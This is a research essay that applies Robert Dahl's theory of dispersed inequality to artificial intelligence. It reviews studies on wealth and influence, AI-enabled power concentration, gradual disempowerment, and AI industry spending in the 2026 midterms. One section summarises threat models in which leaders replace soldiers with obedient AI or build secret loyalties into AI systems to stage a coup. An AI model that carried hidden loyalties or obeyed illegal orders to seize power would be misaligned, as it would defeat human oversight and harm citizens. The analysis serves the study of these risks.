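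Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the rich and the middle usually wanted the same thing. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only about a tenth of proposals, and the rich won 53 per cent of those. Biggs gives the middle's share as 43 per cent, but it must be 47, because every proposal either passed or failed and so one side won each time. The overall success rate of the rich was therefore only about 0.6 percentage points higher than the middle's.

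Both results can be correct because the studies measure different things. Suppose that 55 per cent of the middle and 80 per cent of the rich support a tax cut. Branham and colleagues would count this as agreement, and if the cut passes, both groups win. Gilens and Page would use the gap between 55 and 80. If proposals like this one pass more often than proposals that the two groups like equally, their method attributes the difference to the influence of the rich. The middle may therefore get what it wants most of the time while having little influence on the outcome, as long as the rich keep wanting the same things.

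The gap is small in Europe too. Biggs reports a study by Persson and Sundell of about 3,000 proposals over forty years, in which governments enacted 57 per cent of the policies the richest fifth favoured and 54 per cent of those the poorest fifth favoured. If disadvantage at the bottom were complete, we would expect a much larger difference than three points. But here too, the poorest fifth may get their way mostly when richer people agree with them.

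These studies provide little evidence about people as rich as Dahl's notables. The 90th percentile includes many doctors and engineers, while the notables on each of Dahl's lists were about 0.2 per cent of adults. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans are far more right-wing on economic policy than the public, and ordinary surveys contain too few of them to study. Pollsters also ask only about proposals that have attracted attention. In 1998 Congress extended copyright terms by twenty years in a voice vote, with no open conflict. Biggs uses this example, and the low tax rate on hedge-fund managers' income, to argue that some of the clearest gains for the wealthy come without a public fight that researchers could measure. Bachrach and Baratz had made a similar argument about New Haven.

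### Billionaires in office

The closest modern counterpart to Dahl's count is *Billionaire Politicians* (2024), in which Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts studied the political careers of more than 2,000 billionaires around the world. Just over 11 per cent had sought or held political office. Those who did mostly aimed for powerful positions and usually won. Billionaires were much more likely to enter politics in autocracies than in democracies.

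In New Haven, 2.5 per cent of the Economic Notables and 0.9 per cent of the Social Notables held party or elective office in 1957 and 1958. The 11 per cent figure for billionaires is much higher, partly because it covers whole careers and includes people who ran and lost, while Dahl's figures cover two years and only people who held a post. Like Dahl's numbers, the 11 per cent can be read in two ways, since billionaires are much more likely than other people to go into politics but nearly nine in ten of them never do.

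The fact that so few do so in democracies doesn't necessarily mean that they have little influence there. Biggs cites a 2016 field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, which found that members of Congress were more likely to meet people described to them as donors than people described as constituents. Political connections can also be converted into money. Former Senate staff who become lobbyists earn about a quarter less once the senator they worked for leaves office, which suggests that much of what their clients had paid for was access.

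The United States has since moved further from the dispersed inequalities Dahl described in New Haven. Voters have twice elected a billionaire, Donald Trump, as president. In 2024 Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, spent more than $250 million to help Trump win, and in 2025 he directed an effort to cut federal spending and staff without having run for office. His wealth gave him a larger role in government than any New Haven banker had, but not a secure one. Musk left within months and quarrelled publicly with Trump, whose authority came from an election and who could manage without him.

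### How Dahl's own view changed

Dahl had already expressed doubts about business in 1976, when he and Lindblom wrote a new preface to *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953). They now held that it was a mistake to treat businessmen as one interest group competing with others, because a market economy gives them a privileged position in politics. This is hard to reconcile with his verdict on New Haven's Economic Notables fifteen years earlier, unless that verdict refers only to people who openly took part in decisions.

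Dahl did not withdraw his findings from the 1950s, but in the 2005 edition of *Who Governs?* he remarked that he would probably write a different book now. Mark Schmitt's generation of readers had reached a similar view in a different way, and The American Prospect suggests keeping dispersed inequality "more as an objective than as a description of reality".

In *On Political Equality* (2006), Dahl described two futures for the United States that he thought were plausible. In the hopeful one, Americans discover that consuming more does not make them happier, and they turn some of their energy from shopping to citizenship. In the other, the same people keep gaining advantages in money, knowledge and access to officials until those with less can no longer catch up, even by making full use of what they have.

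## The argument that control of AI would make influence cumulative

Several writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about something like the less hopeful of Dahl's two futures. They reason that powerful people have always relied on others to work, fight and administer for them, and that AI may end this reliance. No author appears to have put the argument in Dahl's terms, but we can reconstruct it from their work in four premises:

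1. People who lead in one political resource depend on others for the rest. Politicians need voters and staff, employers need workers, and governments need soldiers and police.
2. Most of those others have influence because they can refuse to work.
3. AI can do much of their work, or soon will.
4. A few people control the most capable AI.

If all four premises are true, those few people could gain several resources at once while needing the consent of fewer people, and dispersed inequalities would become cumulative. Voters are an exception to the second premise because their influence comes from their votes, not their work. Elections are therefore one of the hardest cases for the argument.

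Dahl explained dispersion mainly through history, arguing that industry, immigration and party competition had separated New Haven's resources. The idea that they stayed separate because each depended on different people is not Dahl's, but it fits what he found. Even Mayor Lee, who pyramided his resources more successfully than anyone else in the city, needed voters, expert staff, party leaders and bankers.

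AI would also arrive in a less equal country than the one Dahl studied. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, contrasts today's extreme inequality of wealth and political influence with the America of the 1950s and 1960s, when incomes and wealth were unusually equal by historical standards. Worldwide, though, power is still far from being held by one group. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

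### Why powerful people need others

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence large institutions deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because economies and governments cannot run without human work. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

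Drago and Laine (2025) make a blunter version of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can vote or rebel. Technology companies, for example, have offered engineers free meals and laundry because good engineers were hard to replace. If AI could do the same work for less, employers would have no reason to be so generous.

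The best evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 both countries earned a little over $8,000 per head from natural resources, and each had had one autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Rulers who do not need taxpayers may therefore neglect them, but some do not. Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on what rulers believe could threaten their hold on power.

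Norway is a harder case for the argument because it has a healthy democracy despite its great oil wealth, including a sovereign fund worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept this and cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This evidence suggests that democracy can survive in a country with strong institutions even if the government no longer relies on taxing its citizens' work.

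But Norway's government still needs people for everything else. Its judges, tax officials and soldiers are Norwegians who could refuse an illegal order. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. No oil state has stopped depending on people in all these areas at once, so neither Norway nor Equatorial Guinea shows what would happen if one did.

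How soon AI could do much of this work depends on how fast it improves. In April 2025 Drago and Laine cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. They also reported that the best models solved 4.4 per cent of a set of real coding problems in 2023 and 49 per cent by the beginning of 2025.

### Money, expertise, information and jobs

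The resources Dahl describes differ in how much their holders depend on other people's work, so AI would help with some more than others. The table adds expertise, which mattered greatly in Lee's rise. It leaves out social standing, which rests on an old family name that AI cannot supply.

| Resource | Whom its holder depends on now | What AI could do | What would still limit its controller |
|---|---|---|---|
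| Money | Workers, customers and lenders | The workers' jobs | Rival firms, and customers' ability to pay |
| Expertise | Professionals and officials | Give advice and write plans | Opponents can use AI too |
| Information | Journalists and informants | Watch people and select their news | People may have other sources |
| Jobs | Workers who want them | The jobs themselves | There are fewer jobs to hand out |
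| Popularity | Voters | Write and target campaign messages | Each citizen still casts one vote |
| Legality | Voters, legislators, judges and officials | Draft laws and carry out orders | AI cannot make an order lawful |

Money is the clearest case. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. It calls this a "cumulative advantage", meaning a growing lead in one resource, whereas Dahl's cumulative inequality requires the same people to lead in other resources too.

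For influence to become cumulative, money would have to convert into other things more easily than it does now. Drago and Laine point out that money is surprisingly hard to turn into first-rate work. Talented people are rare, a rich person without the same talent may not recognise them, and many care more about their art or science than about pay. An AI system with the same abilities could be copied for anyone who could afford the chips to run it.

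This would matter most to rich people who now take little part in politics. The notable in the earlier example had 100 units of resources and used 2 per cent of them with a skill of 0.5, giving him an influence of 1. The politician had an influence of 8. Suppose that AI does the notable's political work, so that he can use 20 per cent of his resources with a skill of 0.9 without spending more of his own time. His influence rises to 18. The politician was already fully skilled and has only 10 units, so his influence cannot exceed 10 however much AI he uses. The figures are invented, but they show why a tool available to everyone may most help people with large unused resources.

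AI would make expertise easy to obtain. Lee had to recruit Edward Logue and keep him, and Logue could have resigned or objected in public. An AI adviser gives its user similar help and has no independent career to protect. But the aldermen could also have used one to check what the federal renewal rules required. Expertise is an advantage only over people who lack it, so AI would concentrate this resource only if some people had much better AI than others.

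AI could give its owners more control over information than John Day Jackson had as the owner of New Haven's newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more of their news, advice and entertainment through AI systems that select and interpret it for them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives the example of people handing over more and more of their decisions to tools that two companies own, which would give those companies influence that nobody voted for. Bias is also harder to notice in millions of private conversations than in a newspaper, where readers and rivals all see the same story.

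Besides controlling what people learn, the controller would gain information about them through surveillance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decisions as ways AI could expand the influence of whoever runs important systems, even if the AI did exactly what its operators intended.

Replacing city clerks with AI could weaken or strengthen a mayor. He would have fewer jobs to give supporters, a resource that the Irish politicians of New Haven used well, but he would also no longer need the clerks' cooperation. If many people then lived on payments from the state, controlling those payments could give officials more power than patronage ever did. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution would give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who would have none over the state. An official would have a great deal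 of power over opponents if he could cut off their incomes, but very little if the law required him to pay everyone the same amount.

### Votes and legal authority

AI cannot vote and a billionaire has only one vote, so whoever controls AI would have to persuade voters to gain popularity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

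Even if they are right, elections may not be safe. Their prediction concerns acts that require a large sacrifice, and voting requires almost none, because one ballot rarely decides anything. AI might change someone's mind about a candidate even if it could never talk him into giving away his savings. In a close race, a campaign also needs to persuade only a few people, and Lee would have become mayor in 1951 if two voters had changed sides.

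On the other hand, both candidates can use AI to persuade voters. Drago and Laine think politics may be among the careers that AI affects least, because most people will want human politicians and because politicians set the rules. AI could help candidates without much money by making campaigns cheaper, but it would help the rich instead if only they could afford the best systems. Either way, the owner of an AI company would have to compete for votes against people who were better known or better liked.

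Whoever controlled AI might not need to be popular if votes came to matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) also warns that concentrated wealth and power could leave only the façade of democracy.

This would end dispersion in a way that Dahl's counts might not show. In the five-person city, Adams came to dominate when wealth counted ten times as much as other resources, although nobody's rank had changed. The owners of AI could remain unpopular and out of office and still prevail, because popularity and office no longer had much effect. A researcher comparing the lists of owners, vote-winners and officials would find mostly different names and might conclude that influence was still dispersed.

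Legality is difficult to obtain for a different reason. An AI system can write an ordinance, but only the aldermen can make it law, so people outside government have to get legal authority through those who have it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), companies with a temporary lead could use it to shape national and international regulation and make the lead permanent. They could also file patents on an unprecedented scale, or buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value. These are ordinary ways of converting one resource into another, and legislators can refuse to cooperate.

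People who already hold office are in a stronger position. They have legality, and they could use AI to avoid the people who normally limit how they use it. The law restrains officials largely because other people refuse to help them break it. New Haven's mayor needed the Board of Finance to approve his budget, and AI would not have changed that rule. But to ignore the Board, he would have needed clerks to pay the bills and police to keep objectors out.

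### Orders that people can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme form of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, and some may refuse or inform on him. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at skills useful in a coup, such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

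Suppose, for example, that a president needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, any one of them can stop it, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. All ten will obey about 3 per cent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of them, only the remaining three must obey, which happens about 34 per cent of the time. Each of those three is as likely to refuse as before, but the president is about twelve times as likely to succeed.

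But AI need not always obey. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and to check them for hidden loyalties. If the seven AI systems in the example reliably refused illegal orders, the president could not succeed. The danger is that copies of one model will probably all behave alike, so replacing ten commanders with ten copies would reduce the number of independent chances for an objection from ten to something closer to one.

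Drago and Laine are also unsure whether AI would make coups easier. They expect an AI army to need the agreement of fewer people, but note that its permissions could be written in code, which may be harder to bypass than soldiers' customs. It would then matter who could change the code. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, and political leaders already in power as possible culprits.

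### A few people with power, or none

So far the argument has been about some people gaining influence over others. Kulveit and colleagues are at least as worried that people as a whole could lose influence to AI systems. These are separate outcomes with different causes:

| | A few people gain influence | People altogether lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decisions | Owners or political leaders who control the AI | AI systems, whoever is nominally in charge |
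| Inequality among people | Extreme and cumulative | Large or small |
| Main cause | Some people have far better AI than others | Everyone gains by handing decisions to AI |
| Obvious remedy | Give more people access to AI | Keep people in charge of decisions, even at some cost |

If a banker, a popular mayor and a newspaper owner each let AI advisers make their decisions, their resources would still be as dispersed as in Dahl's New Haven, but none of the three would be governing. People could even be perfectly equal and have no influence. Dahl's distinction between cumulative and dispersed inequalities concerns how resources are divided among people, so it does not cover this case.

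This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that insists on human approval of every decision may lose to one that does not, and that governments face similar pressure from rival states. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative case, rapid economic growth could hide the loss of influence.

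In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks under what conditions AI gaining power would mean people losing it. The answer depends partly on whether power means power over others or the power to do things. A medical AI that helps doctors cure more patients gives people more power to do what they want, and it need not have power over anyone. If the same system decides which patients receive treatment and nobody can overrule it, people have lost control over that decision, even if more of them recover.

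One outcome could lead to the other, because an owner who used AI to gain control of a country might find the AI's decisions too fast and complicated to follow, and end up as a figurehead. The remedies can also conflict. Spreading AI widely makes rule by a few less likely, but it also means more firms and governments compete by delegating to it. *The Intelligence Curse* still favours spreading it, but admits that dangerous people would get access too, and that fear of them would give governments a reason to centralise control again.

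The loss need not be permanent in either case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not show that it would be, and that one must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. *AI's Economic Peril to Democracy*, from Brookings, offers one possible explanation. If human labour loses value, inequality grows and elites gain influence. A weakened democracy is then less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality grows further. The two sides disagree about whether that cycle can start in a country that still has free elections.

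### Competition, open models and state power

Several companies make advanced AI, and customers who dislike one can switch to another. As long as that is true, no single company can control everyone's information or charge whatever it likes. Competition may also pass much of the benefit to customers, so the company that builds a useful model does not necessarily get the wealth the model creates.

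Competition does less to prevent rule by a small class, because rival companies can still want the same laws. Like the New Haven employers in Petras's objection, AI companies have interests in common. Kulveit and colleagues note that these companies all have reason to oppose some kinds of regulation.

Models that anyone can download are a stronger check, because their makers cannot withdraw them from people they dislike. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

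A lag of a few months matters more when AI progresses faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a model three months behind can manage tasks about 74 per cent as long as the leader can. If it doubled twice as fast, the figure would be about 55 per cent. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes how a lead could grow suddenly if one laboratory's AI began to improve itself.

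A downloaded model is also of limited use without computers to run it. A neighbourhood association and a large company may have the same model, but the company can run a million copies while the association runs one. Open models would therefore spread expertise more evenly than they would spread the ability to replace a workforce.

Even one copy could be valuable to people who now have no expert help. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, Etzioni describes the computer scientist Daphne Koller's view that AI will make powerful reasoning abundant, much as earlier Americans made electricity abundant. The families whom renewal displaced in the 1960s had a legal right to decent housing, and an AI adviser could have explained that right and written their letters. If AI raised a poor resident's political skill from 0.2 to 0.8 and a rich resident's from 0.8 to 1, the rich resident would go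 from being four times as skilled as the poor one to 1.25 times as skilled.

That is a real gain, but only in skill. It would not give the poor resident more money, and it would not have helped the many displaced families who did not expect anyone to listen. Officials also have limited time, so if every resident can send an excellent letter, a mayor may pay less attention to letters and more to people he already knows.

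Governments can control companies more directly, by taxing them, regulating them, breaking them up or refusing to buy from them. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the United States government's designation of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as a supply-chain risk. The case suggests that officials can still act against a company that controls advanced AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan mention it as a worrying example of state control, and they fear that efforts to restrict dangerous AI would permanently expand the government's powers over research and publishing.

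State power over companies therefore keeps resources dispersed only if power within the state is divided. When a legislature taxes an AI company and courts can overrule a minister, money and legality stay in different hands. A president who takes over the company's systems and uses them without such limits controls both resources.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the argument. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They argue that AI has been similarly slow to change work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

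They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting organisations to adopt those products. Rapid progress in AI models is compatible with their view, since a hospital or court may take years to trust a system that already passes every test. In their 2026 essay, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable were increasing.

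They also expect people to stay in control. As AI takes over more tasks, more human jobs will consist of telling it what to do, checking the results and stopping it when something goes wrong. This answers the claim that the controllers of AI could do without other people, because anyone who supervises an important system can refuse to cooperate.

However, if one person oversees work that once took a hundred, whoever controls the AI needs only that person's cooperation and can choose them carefully. Influence could therefore become more concentrated even if AI always stays under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military AI, so it does not address the use of AI to replace soldiers in a coup.

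Other writers reject the comparison with electricity. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the claims of slow adoption and of limits on how fast AI can improve. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. This is a good objection, since we would see a slow start under either view.

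Narayanan and Kapoor list the concentration of power among AI's possible dangers, alongside inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy, and think such problems deserve more attention if AI is a normal technology. They recommend promoting competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. All three would help keep political resources in different hands, and slow adoption of AI would give people time to put these measures in place.

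In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks people would use that time to fight back. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict, protest and other reactions that could slow or reverse the trend. This resembles Dahl's argument that the more a leader threatens people, the more of their slack, or unused resources, they put into stopping him.

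Jedlička is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to correct the problem, and argue that these may move it elsewhere. For example, a state strong enough to restrain AI companies might be harder for citizens to restrain. But he is right that they give resistance too small a role. Their best reply is that AI could reduce slack itself. A strike is a powerful threat only while employers need the strikers, and protest becomes harder if the police can predict it. People who wait to act until AI has replaced them will have fewer resources to mobilise than they have now.

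### When each side would be right

The two sides disagree mostly about facts that are still uncertain:

| Question | Influence would become cumulative if | Resources would stay dispersed if |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI replace people or assist them? | A few supervisors can run a company, ministry or army | Organisations still need many people who can refuse |
| How far ahead is the best AI? | A small lead brings a large and growing advantage | Others catch up before the leaders can exploit it |
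| Who can afford to use it? | Only a few can pay for computing power on a large scale | Ordinary groups can run enough AI to matter |
| Do the same people gain other resources? | Owners and officials combine, or one takes over from the other | Companies, parties, courts and voters keep checking one another |
| Can people reverse a mistake? | Elections and court rulings no longer change what happens | Voters can remove officials, and officials can still restrain owners |

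AI could greatly concentrate wealth and expertise while politicians its owners disliked remained popular. Society would then be more unequal than Dahl's New Haven, but its inequalities would not be fully cumulative.

Measuring the change will require measuring each resource separately. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound measure of how much power different organisations have over AI. Such a score could show that a company had become more powerful but not, on its own, whether it led in every resource or was far ahead in one. Drago and Laine suggest a simpler warning sign, the share of government revenue that comes from companies instead of people's work. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent.

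This share alone is not enough to settle the question, as Norway's figure shows. A government could raise most of its money from AI companies and still answer to its citizens if they could vote it out and the people or machines carrying out its orders would then obey its successor.

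## What AI companies' political influence shows so far

Dahl tested claims about New Haven's elite by listing its members, choosing several areas of decision-making and counting who got proposals adopted or stopped. Researchers could do the same for the people who control AI. Nobody seems to have published such a count, but events since 2025 provide enough evidence for a partial one.

### How to count AI notables

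The list of names has to come first, as Dahl's 1958 test requires. For a study of 2025 and 2026, a person could qualify as an AI notable by being, on 1 January 2025:

- the chief executive, president or chairman of one of the ten leading developers of AI models;
- the head of one of the five largest designers of AI chips;
- the head of one of the twenty companies with the most data-centre capacity;
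- the owner of at least 5 per cent of any of these companies.

These cut-offs are as arbitrary as Dahl's were. They would include Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. They might leave out Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in AI companies who are among the industry's largest political donors, so it would be worth doing one count with big investors and one without.

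| Issue-area | A notable initiates if | A notable vetoes if |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Officials adopt a rule or exemption he proposed | Officials drop a planned restriction because he opposed it |
| State and federal AI law | A text he drafted or proposed takes effect | A bill that had enough support fails because of him |
| Data-centre siting | A community accepts a site he proposed, despite opposition | A planned ban or moratorium fails because of him |
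| Election campaigns | A candidate he backed wins and would otherwise have lost | A candidate he opposed loses and would otherwise have won |

Dahl's 1958 test also requires that somebody wanted a different result. The researcher should find out what officials had planned before they heard from the notables. Nobody knew this in the dispute over Mayor Lee's Citizens Action Commission.

An over-representation ratio would be almost useless on a national scale. Suppose the list has 100 names. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a single AI notable among fifty decision leaders would make AI notables over-represented by a factor of 54,000. It would be better to compare them with 100 heads and owners of equally large companies in industries such as oil, banking and medicine, judging each person on decisions about their own industry. If ten of the AI notables and nine of the others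 were decision leaders, AI would seem to add little to ordinary business influence.

The same comparison applies to individual cases. A notable has turned control of AI into influence if he succeeded by using something only that control gives him, such as the models themselves or the government's need for his cooperation. If an equally rich oil company owner could have got the same result, wealth alone explains it.

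### Musk in and out of government

In early 2025 Elon Musk held more kinds of resources than any notable in New Haven. Besides his fortune, he controlled the social network X and the AI company xAI. He also worked to cut federal spending through the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up on his first day in office.

Musk's AI company probably had little to do with his appointment. A donor with no AI company could have spent as much to elect Trump and used a social network to promote him. Musk's appointment is an example of conversion, because he used his fortune to gain office, but wealth alone would explain it.

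The combination lasted a little over four months. Musk held a temporary post that the law limits to 130 days' work a year. When he left at the end of May 2025, he lost his legal authority but kept his money, his network and his AI company. In June he urged Congress to reject Trump's main tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies. Congress passed the bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July. In Dahl's terms, Musk had tried and failed to veto an important proposal.

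By September 2026 Musk was back at the White House with other executives, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports the technology journalist Casey Newton's view that Musk and pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing for the nearly half a billion dollars they spent on that year's midterm elections. AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million on congressional races, so most of that money was probably Musk's.

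### The 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a group that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Two networks of super PACs supplied most of the AI money. One of them, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million.

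The other network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards, but it had industry funding. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Anthropic announced it had donated $20 million to the network. The AI notables were divided, much as Dahl found New Haven's businessmen were, so a victory for Public First would also be a victory for some of them.

Brad Carson, the former congressman who founded Public First, told NOTUS, a news site, that he would rather have his side's $50 million and 85 per cent of public sentiment than the other side's $100 million and 15 per cent. Dahl would have recognised this comparison of money with popular support. The percentages were a campaigner's claim, but a Gallup poll had found that 80 per cent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development.

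By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups on Leading the Future's side, according to Fortune (2026). Much of this money went into one Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was a candidate.

The table lists some of the main contests, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

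| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
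| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores's defeat was probably not a successful veto by Leading the Future, though it looks like one. His supporters in Public First had outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. One observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) thought it remarkable that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result.

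*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), an article published in the newsletter Transformer the day after the general election, concluded that the industry's super PACs had failed while the safety groups had "won big". The results support the first claim better than the second. Leading the Future lost the competitive general-election race on which it spent the most, in South Carolina, where the winner, Annie Andrews, mocked her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Hashim calls this the only competitive race the group entered, but Sataua also counts Montana and Florida among the most competitive ones, and the group's candidate won in Florida. Public First did well in Colorado and Nebraska but badly in Florida, Alabama and its most expensive contest, in New York. Support for AI safety seems to have helped candidates more than money from either network did.

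Even the industry's losses are weak evidence about the effect of its money, because Republicans were losing almost everywhere. Hashim thought the Democrats might finish with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Newton attributes much of the result to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, though he thinks anger at the government's closeness to technology companies also contributed. Hashim says AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives more weight to voters' anxiety about AI. A researcher could separate the effect of the money from that of the party by comparing the candidates the industry supported with similar Republicans who received none of its money.

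Win rates would be a poor measure of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, looks at Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose candidates won 86 of 93 races. They won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were really competitive. Supporting a certain winner does not count as an initiation, since the candidate would have won anyway. White often adds crypto and AI spending together, and about $170 million of her $250 million total came from crypto, so the total reflects crypto's spending more than AI's.

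Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, about $10 million in all, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). This spending did not affect who sits in Congress, but it may bring access to the members who won, as donations did in the field experiment with members of Congress. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Altman, whose company's president was one of the network's biggest donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

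The midterms therefore mostly show the industry failing to convert money, rather than control over AI, into political influence. Buying advertisements requires no control over AI, and a mining company with $79 million could have done the same. Super PACs can also have indirect influence if politicians fear them. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less from now on, which would be a larger loss than a Senate seat.

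### Data centres and local voters

Voters had more direct influence over where companies could build. On the same day, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Newsroom America reports that at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. According to Hashim, the bank Goldman Sachs warned that temporary moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American capacity.

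This comes close to meeting Dahl's 1958 condition, because the two sides openly wanted different things. The companies wanted to build data centres, and Trump supported them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he promised at the White House in September that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities". Voters rejected the data centres anyway, just as residents of the Hill had kept out the metal houses.

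In these places the companies failed to turn their resources into influence. But a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised, so 40 defeats out of 41 do not show how often companies get what they want. A fair count would also include sites that local officials approved without a public vote.

Companies can also move data centres to other states or countries, as Newton points out. Analysts cited by Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected spending on AI to remain strong in 2027. A town can block a building on its own land without stopping the industry's growth, and a town that wants the tax revenue may offer companies generous terms. Lindblom's argument about the need for investment predicts this, but the argument applies to car factories as well as data centres.

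### The accord Zuckerberg drafted

The best evidence that control of AI can bring influence is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.) Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, was the first to report that the idea came from Zuckerberg.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes how the accord came about. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for China's president. He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Huang helped gather support. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and government officials had also helped shape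 the text.

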